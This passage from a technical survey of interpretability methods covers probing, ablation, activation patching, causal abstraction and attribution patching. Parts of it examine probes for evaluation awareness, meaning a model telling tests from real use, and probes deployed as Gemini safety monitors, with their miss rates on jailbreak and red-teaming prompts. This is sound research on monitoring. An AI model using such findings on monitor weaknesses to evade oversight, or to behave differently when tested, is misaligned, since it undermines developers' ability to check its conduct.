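K is the number of possible labels and t₁ is the size of the first block. The total code length is small only if the probe learns the labels from few examples. A second version, the *variational code*, directly counts the information in the probe's weights. The two versions gave similar results.

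Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. Yet the real labels took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302, compared with about 5,100 for either set without a probe. Code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten probe settings tested on this layer, although accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them.

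Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works, and linear probes also have theoretical support. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild conditions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical outputs can differ only by an affine transformation, such as a rotation, stretch or shift. They argue that a fair family of probes should perform equally well in either set of coordinates. The only families that meet this condition and have limited capacity, in a precise sense, are polynomials up to a fixed degree, and linear probes are the degree-one case. On a task about agreement between tokens, certain degree-two probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 AUROC points, so a linear probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent.

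### Deleting what the probe found

None of these scores shows whether the model uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They used *iterative nullspace projection*, which involves fitting a linear probe, removing the directions it used, and fitting a new probe to what remains, until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can damage a model.

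The model was BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Before any deletion, it predicted about 94% of words correctly when the input included the word being predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
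| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is the clearest evidence that the model uses the information, because removing random directions did much less damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true tags as an extra input and retrained its output stage, word accuracy recovered fully. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because deleting 738 of 768 dimensions removes almost all of the activation.

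Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, yet deleting it did not lower accuracy when the model could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did (57.5%). Even a deletion that truly had no effect would be ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues note, because a model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route.

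### Refitting the probe

Many studies use a shorter version of this test that removes only the direction w of a single probe:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Researchers who delete a property from a model's activations treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and a small drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the altered activations to check whether the deletion removes the property at all.

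The experiments used five architectures, including a transformer and several recurrent designs, each with four layers and 128-dimensional activations. Each architecture learned three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones (parity), composing permutations of three objects, and counting open brackets. Training each combination with four random seeds produced 60 models. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy after removing one direction was within 0.02 of the original.

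For example, suppose an activation stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. Because y is still in the activation either way, neither outcome shows whether the model needs it.

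Both patterns appeared in the experiments. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, while new probes still read the bracket count perfectly. On parity and permutations, deletion lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. The same doubt applies to the bracket-closing transformers of Sharma, Dawes and Raval, where deleting the probe's directions did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. That result only counts as evidence against the transformers using the depth information if a refitted probe could no longer find it.

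Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 directions and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost. On parity and permutations, the average loss was between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% for random directions. The models therefore relied heavily on representations that had looked irrelevant under the one-direction test.

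Some of these results are stronger than others. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the 100-direction limit before a new probe fell to chance. One recurrent network, an LSTM, lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy on parity while a new probe still read parity correctly 86% of the time. By Jiang's own argument, that drop cannot establish necessity. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, gives stronger evidence on the same task. Removing about 66 directions left new probes at 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and eliminated 97% of the model's above-chance accuracy, while random deletions did not reduce it. One run of the original Mamba is a counterexample, because the model still solved the task after the deletion of 23 directions made parity unreadable to a linear probe. A nonlinear copy of parity could have survived, since the procedure removes only what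 a linear probe can read.

Testing the bracket results requires a smaller deletion, because removing 100 of the 128 directions is destructive even when they are chosen at random. With 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 83% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% when the directions were random.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also differ from the layer where changing activations affects the model most. In Pythia-160m, fine-tuned to count brackets, probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction lowered performance most in layer 7, by 30 percentage points. Swapping activations between inputs, covered in the next section, shows more directly what a layer contributes.

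### What the labels leave mixed together

Control tasks help detect a probe that is too powerful. They help less when the labels coincide with some other property of the data, because even the simplest probe can then detect that property instead.

Probes for *evaluation awareness* show how this happens. Developers want to know whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use, and researchers have looked for this by training probes on activations to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. But benchmark questions also look different, often with lettered answer options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and format separately. Another language model rewrote users' requests as benchmark-style questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as informal test prompts. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token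 activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, whereas the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Standard probe: share called "evaluation" | Paired probe: share called "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
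| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it had been trained on, but it had learned to detect their format. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not relying on formality. The paired probe did much better, but this is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested, because the probe's informal test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which it may have learned to detect.

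Even when the format stays constant, the wording of the training prompts can determine the result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and placed identical task texts inside each. Combining the two sets of phrasings gave 36 *wrappers*, each with its own difference-of-means direction. A model's score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, measured on 400 separate prompts.

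Two earlier studies disagreed about whether such scores rise or fall with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wrapper, with 21 positive correlations and 15 negative. A correlation over four models is unreliable, but two other model families, one with six sizes, also showed both positive and negative correlations. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Two directions built from the same wrapper with different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction, while directions from different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37.

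The 400 scoring prompts were also flawed, because a classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also adapted the control task to this kind of probe by randomly flipping which member of each training pair counted as the positive example. The resulting directions carry no information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the values that one of the earlier studies had published for four models. Averaging over wrappers would improve comparisons between models, while adding more test prompts would hardly help. Noël estimates that about nine wrappers are enough if the real differences between models are as large as the published ones.

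### Numerical noise

Deployment adds a smaller source of variation. A server rounds numbers differently depending on how many requests it processes together (the batch size) and which number format it uses, so the same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and tested each under batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and up to three number formats.

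When probes read the end of the prompt, accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.08% of individual verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth token that the model had generated, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the generated text differed between runs. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks next, and the two runs then continue differently. The verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged and in 0.15% where they matched. Accuracy still moved by only 0.3 points on average, because about as many verdicts flipped one way as the other. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive than these probes, because monitors work on harder cases with smaller margins.

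### Probes as monitors

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the information the probe detects, because detection requires only that the information be present. Its usefulness depends mainly on whether it still works on inputs unlike its training data.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), using probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The test data added known jailbreaks, attack prompts from automated red teaming, and very long prompts, with those from ordinary traffic averaging over 900,000 tokens. Harmless test prompts included legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. The main metric was a weighted error rate in which a false alarm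 on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data. They compared the probes with older probe designs and with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
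| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Sliding-window probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request in a very long prompt barely affects the result. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it also failed on long prompts unless trained on them, which made training 22 times as expensive. The sliding-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It handled long prompts after training only on short ones.

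A variant of this probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, which beats Flash Lite but not Flash or Pro, although the paper's text says it outperformed all the language models. Cost is a stronger argument for probes, which run at less than a ten-thousandth of the price of a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Every classifier was weak on adversarial prompts. The sliding-window probe missed 42% of the red-teaming prompts, and Flash missed 21%. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

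A new model normally needs a new probe because its activations use different coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred shared examples, which gives every model the same coordinates. They trained probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the target model. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice MMLU questions, AUROC fell only from 96.2% to 95.9%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it fell from 89.1% to 72.5%, so a transferred probe still needs testing on the new model.

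## Swapping and ablating activations: measuring what the model uses

Probes cannot show what a model relies on, so researchers also intervene on its activations. The result depends heavily on what replaces the original activation.

### Three ways to ablate

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's activation with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average activation over a set of inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the component's activation on another input, which the researcher draws at random or picks as a counterpart to the current one.

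In an invented example, a component's activation is a single number, 11 for plural sentences and 9 for singular ones, and the behaviour score is that number minus 9. On a plural sentence the score is 2. Zero ablation lowers it to −9, an effect of 11. Mean ablation inserts 10 and has an effect of 1. Inserting the value from a singular sentence has an effect of 2. Inserting a randomly drawn activation has an average effect of 1, because half the draws leave the value unchanged.

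Zero is not a neutral value here, as zero ablation requires, because the later layers depend on a constant of about 10 that has nothing to do with the sentence. Zeroing removes that constant along with the information. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but it requires the later layers to respond to the average as they would to an ordinary value, and no sentence produces a 10. If the score were (activation − 10)², singular and plural sentences would both score 1 and the average would score 0, so mean ablation would show an effect even though the component's variation between sentences doesn't change the score.

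Resampling replaces a component's activation with its value on a second input, so it inserts only values that the component really takes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, cites this advantage for its counterfactual swaps. Resampling assumes that the two inputs differ only in the property being tested. If a singular sentence and a plural one are also about different topics, the swap changes both number and topic. The inserted value may also clash with the rest of the run, because there may be no single input that produces that combination of activations.

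Whichever value the researcher picks, the conclusion applies only to the intervention and prompts tested. In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, changing an activation so that a model refuses more often doesn't show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold up against a new jailbreak.

### Patching in two directions

Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, chosen input. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then inserts it while running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location.

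For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, noising (a corrupted activation in a normal run) gave a far smaller effect than denoising (the reverse). An idealised pair of heads shows how such a gap can arise:

| | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No loss | Full recovery |
| Both heads are needed | Full loss | No recovery |

Noising tests whether the model needs the component in a normal run. Denoising tests whether the component's normal activation is enough when the rest of the run is corrupted. GPT-2 small is close to the first row because it has backup heads, so a researcher who only tried noising would underestimate the importance of head 9.9. Researchers can tell which row applies by patching the two heads separately and then together.

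If the prompts have the same length, patching every position of a layer reproduces the other run's output exactly, because everything later depends only on that layer. Patching part of a layer mixes the two runs, and the mixture can push the output further than either input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the adjective and verb positions of film reviews in Pythia-410m and restored 120.3% of the difference between the two runs at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15.

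### Swapping a variable

Ablation and patching show that a component matters but not what it computes. *Causal abstraction* tests a hypothesis about the computation, expressed as a small algorithm with named variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this framework into a general theory.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher thinks that it computes a + b first. She names a place in the network that should hold this intermediate sum. The test has four steps:

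1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the normal output is 6.
2. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and store the activation at the named place.
3. In the algorithm, set a + b to its source value of 9 and keep c = 3 from the base. The predicted output is 12.
4. Run the network on the base input with the stored activation inserted, and check whether it outputs 12.

This swap is an *interchange intervention*. An output of 6 would mean that the activation had no effect, and 15 that it carried the whole sum. An output of 12 fits an activation that holds a + b, but it also fits one that holds b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). Using (2, 6, 9) as the source distinguishes the three, because the output would be 11 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 13 for a + c.

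Researchers therefore test many pairs and report *interchange intervention accuracy*:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction / all pairs tested

The choice of pairs affects this number. If the swap should leave the output unchanged on half of them, a network scores 50% even if the swap never changes its output.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests what should stay the same. If a place holds only a + b, its activation on (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation on (2, 1, 7), since a + b is 3 in both cases, and the output should remain 6. The procedure replaces activations throughout the network at once. Where the hypothesis assigns a variable, the replacement comes from a random input with the same value of that variable. Where the hypothesis calls an activation irrelevant, any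 input will do. The score is the share of performance that survives:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − intact loss)

Loss measures prediction error, and the random loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with the wrong inputs. A low score counts against the hypothesis. A high score is weaker evidence, because a hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent allows no real replacements, so it scores 1 without explaining anything.

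### Learning where to swap

An interchange intervention needs a place to swap, and a variable may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron or head. Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* in 2023 to find such directions. The researcher picks a layer, a position and a number of dimensions k. A trainable matrix rotates the base and source activations, the first k rotated coordinates of the source replace those of the base, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary activation. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions, while the network's own weights stay fixed. With k = 1, the search learns one direction v of length 1:

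patched activation = base activation + (v · source − v · base) v

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value.

Because the search optimises for an effect on the output, it may find a direction that changes the output but that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. It copies its input x to the output through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

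Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, because variation in the disconnected first unit has activated the dormant second one.

### An illusion in GPT-2, and a reply

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in the circuit for Mary and John. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the circuit should carry this information, and one in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly. That MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on the output.

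Each patch came from the same sentence with the two names in the opposite order. A 100% drop in logit difference means that the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| What the patch replaces | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
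| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual direction's. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual direction is a faithful representation. They also considered whether the MLP might contain two real copies of the variable that cancel out, but found this implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

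Developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They see these cases as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. When they applied the removal test to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the sound choice, the unit kept only 20% of its effect.

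That figure depends on whether the vector is rescaled. Removing the disconnected part shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% and looks better than the sound one, but with rescaling both keep 100%. Either way, the removal test can't identify the sound direction in the tiny network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels are artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream.

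Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant even if it rarely flips an answer alone. But patching the whole MLP activation did not have a similar effect. It slightly *increased* the preference for the right name, which weakens this defence. That row of the table is the most informative for a claim about what the model uses on these prompts.

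The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction only had to produce one answer. Training on many examples and testing on different ones guards against this.

Wu and colleagues also showed that the search can add to what patching whole heads reveals. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached 70% interchange intervention accuracy, but no direction within a single layer-8 head scored above zero. Even together, heads 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues had singled out, scored below 20%. So the information about name order seems to be spread over many heads.

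### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned residual direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the entire residual stream that contains it (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

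Suppose that two inputs differ by (1, 0) at some place in the network, and that the behaviour score rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Patching both coordinates raises the score by 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, and patching only along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.21. The first of these partial patches raises the score too much because it moves the second coordinate by 0.35, although the two inputs don't differ there.

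Distributed alignment search usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect of the patch grows, so it tends to select directions whose effect exceeds that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess in fourteen models at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The learned direction exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed for the full effect instead of the largest one, the median difference from the full effect was 3%. Testing on new sentence templates did not remove the excess in the Mary-and-John task, so held-out examples are not a sufficient control.

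Deeper in the network, patching the learned direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The difference was significant at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small models. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the verb of a film review, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of changing the input, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, so the direction worked mainly by changing where later heads attend.

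Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation beside every learned effect. Any excess over the whole-activation effect can be attributed to the training objective. If the whole activation has no effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer, a learned effect is not evidence that the model uses that location. This control catches the MLP direction in GPT-2. It misses the illusion in the tiny network, where the patch has exactly the full effect, because it checks only the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. The removal test has the opposite aim, so the two are worth running together.

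### The causal-variable track of MIB

Mueller and colleagues built MIB partly to compare methods for finding variables. Its second track covers circuits. The causal-variable track has five tasks: the Mary-and-John prompts, two-digit addition, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and facts about cities from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL. The Mary-and-John prompts are run on GPT-2 small, and the other four tasks on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The colour questions are also run on Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Only prompts the model answers correctly count.

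For addition, the variable is whether the sum carries a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, only the base carries a one, so swapping the variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. For multiple choice, the two variables are the position of the right option and the answer letter. Suppose the right option is D, the fourth, in the base, and Q, the second of options labelled P to S, in the source. Swapping the position should produce B, the second letter in the base, and swapping the answer letter should produce Q. A method that cannot separate the two variables will fail one of these tests.

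The score is interchange intervention accuracy, except on the names task, where it compares predicted and actual logit differences. The table gives results for Llama-3.1 8B as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Coordinates" are the individual entries of the activation, which MIB calls neurons. A trained mask selects which coordinates, principal components (the directions of greatest variation) or SAE latents to swap.

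| Method | Colour questions: letter | Colour questions: position | Science questions: position | Addition: carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 90 (99) | 78 (93) | 74 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Coordinates | 85 (98) | 57 (66) | 69 (82) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 49 (60) | 65 (76) | 72 (83) | 47 (61) |
| SAE latents | 74 (99) | 56 (66) | 55 (67) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 74 (100) | 49 (69) | 47 (72) | 35 (46) |

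Distributed alignment search had the best average in almost every case, partly because it was the only method that could construct features for the variable in question, while the others had to choose from a fixed set. That doesn't explain the result for SAE latents, which used the same kind of mask as plain coordinates but did no better, apart from differences of about a point on some of the city facts.

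No method convincingly located the carried 1 in addition. Results were at chance for Gemma-2 and only slightly better for Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly, in which case a rotation can't isolate it. A community competition built on MIB later in the year tested non-linear methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this track from methods that used non-linear functions or small neural networks in training.

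### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Non-linear methods replace the rotation with a more flexible *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates activations into variables and back. This flexibility can make a high score meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still lead to every output. Roughly, the map can then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces that answer, so the network need not carry out the algorithm itself.

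Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used a version of the Mary-and-John task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the algorithm fitted the largest model almost perfectly before and throughout the model's training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Untrained models of every size gave a perfect fit, so accuracy alone could not distinguish a network that had learned the task from one with random weights.

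Restricting the map to rotations helps. With a linear map, accuracy rose over training roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the restriction assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and there is good evidence that some features are not linear. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task and that the restriction is not a complete safeguard. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older dispute over how powerful a probe should be, which was also never settled.

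Two controls address this objection. One is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and discount any accuracy it reaches there. The other is to change the content of the test examples. The flexible maps did well on new prompts that reused names from training, but failed when the names were new. MIB's private test set for this task also uses new names and objects, which gives some protection against maps that memorise the ones in the training data.

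## Attribution methods and how their scores are checked

Patching measures an effect directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs, and testing every connection between components would take many more. An *attribution method* estimates the effects without intervening. It gives each input or component an *attribution score*. Researchers can check these scores against the effects they measure by patching some of the components.

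### Replacing an intervention with a gradient

The *gradient* of the behaviour score M with respect to an activation a lists how fast M changes as each entry of a increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all of a network's activations in a single backward pass.

Suppose patching replaces a with a′. Over a short distance M is close to a straight line, so its value after the patch is about

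M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · gradient at a

Rearranging gives an estimate of the intervention effect:

M(a) − M(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · gradient at a

The right-hand side is the attribution score. Neel Nanda proposed this shortcut in 2023 and called it *attribution patching*. It takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, however many components there are. The number of runs in exact patching grows with the number of components times the number of prompts (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). In the GPT-2 example, attribution patching needs 3,000 passes instead of 144,000.

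### Saturation and integrated gradients

The estimate fails when M is not linear between a and a′. Suppose M(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the intact activation is 2 and the replacement is 0, patching lowers the score from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the attribution score is 0. The gradient at the replacement value is 1, so using it instead gives 2 × 1 = 2, which is too large.

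Attention saturates in a similar way, which Tanyel and Ayvaz list as a known blind spot of attribution patching. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.99. The slope of that weight with respect to the token's query-key product is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a patch lowers the product by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.10, to 0.89, but it actually falls to 0.004.

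*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over T points on the straight line from a′ to a:

score = (a − a′) · average gradient at the points a′ + ((i − 0.5)/T)(a − a′), for i = 1 to T

In the example with T = 4, the points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. Some implementations place the points at i/T instead. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints, as here, because their error shrinks as 1/T² without extra computation. Even a single midpoint can help. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at the last activation before the output, gradients taken halfway between the two inputs gave estimates close to the true effect. Across all pairs of inputs, taken in both directions, the usual gradient at the starting point had an error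 roughly twice as large and opposite in sign.

Integrated gradients was designed for inputs such as pixels or token embeddings, and it moves them all together from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values. The scores add up to the total change in M, but they need not match the effect of changing one input alone. If M = min(a + b, 1) and both inputs go from 0 to 1, each gets a score of 0.5, even though removing either one has no effect because the other is enough. A similar mismatch could arise with GPT-2 small's backup heads. The scores of 0.5 may be preferable for dividing credit between the inputs, but they don't predict the effect of ablating just one, which is zero.

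### From inputs to connections

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a component v contains the output of each earlier component u as a separate term. The *edge* from u to v is the route by which that term reaches v. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), the method of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates the effect of changing one such term:

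EAP score = (u's output on the normal prompt − u's output on the corrupted prompt) · gradient of M with respect to v's input

Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as a candidate circuit.

EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to edges. It moves the token embeddings in a straight line from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in T steps, computes the gradients at each step, and uses their average in the EAP formula. Each step needs one backward pass for all edges together, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges. However, the activations inside the network generally don't follow a straight line when the embeddings do, so the score for a single edge is an approximation even with many steps.

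### Agreement and size

Barez and colleagues define two metrics that compare attribution scores with measured effects:

effect agreement = correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects

effect-size error = average of |attribution score − intervention effect|

They compute both across prompts for a fixed set of components. Many studies instead compute them across components, which tests whether the method finds the components that matter.

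A method can do well on one of the two metrics and poorly on the other. Suppose three components have attribution scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and true effects of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. The correlation is perfect, but the mean error is 0.58. The scores rank the components correctly, and halving them would make them exact. A low mean error can also be misleading. If three of 144 heads have an effect of 1.0 and the rest have none, a method that gives every head a score of zero has a mean error of only 0.02, even though it fails to identify any of the three heads that matter.

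The original tests of EAP found both kinds of error. Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of edges, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so the scores were about twice as large as the effects. For one outlying edge, the behaviour score flattened as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the gradient at the starting point overestimated the effect. EAP was still good at finding circuits, because that only requires ranking the important edges highest. In MIB, attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits.

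How well attribution patching approximates measured effects depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared predicted and measured effects in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. For changes to direction words in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative.

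### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. They added a second-order term, which measures how M curves in the direction of the patch, and applied it either once or in five smaller steps. The table gives the mean error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

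| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410m, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
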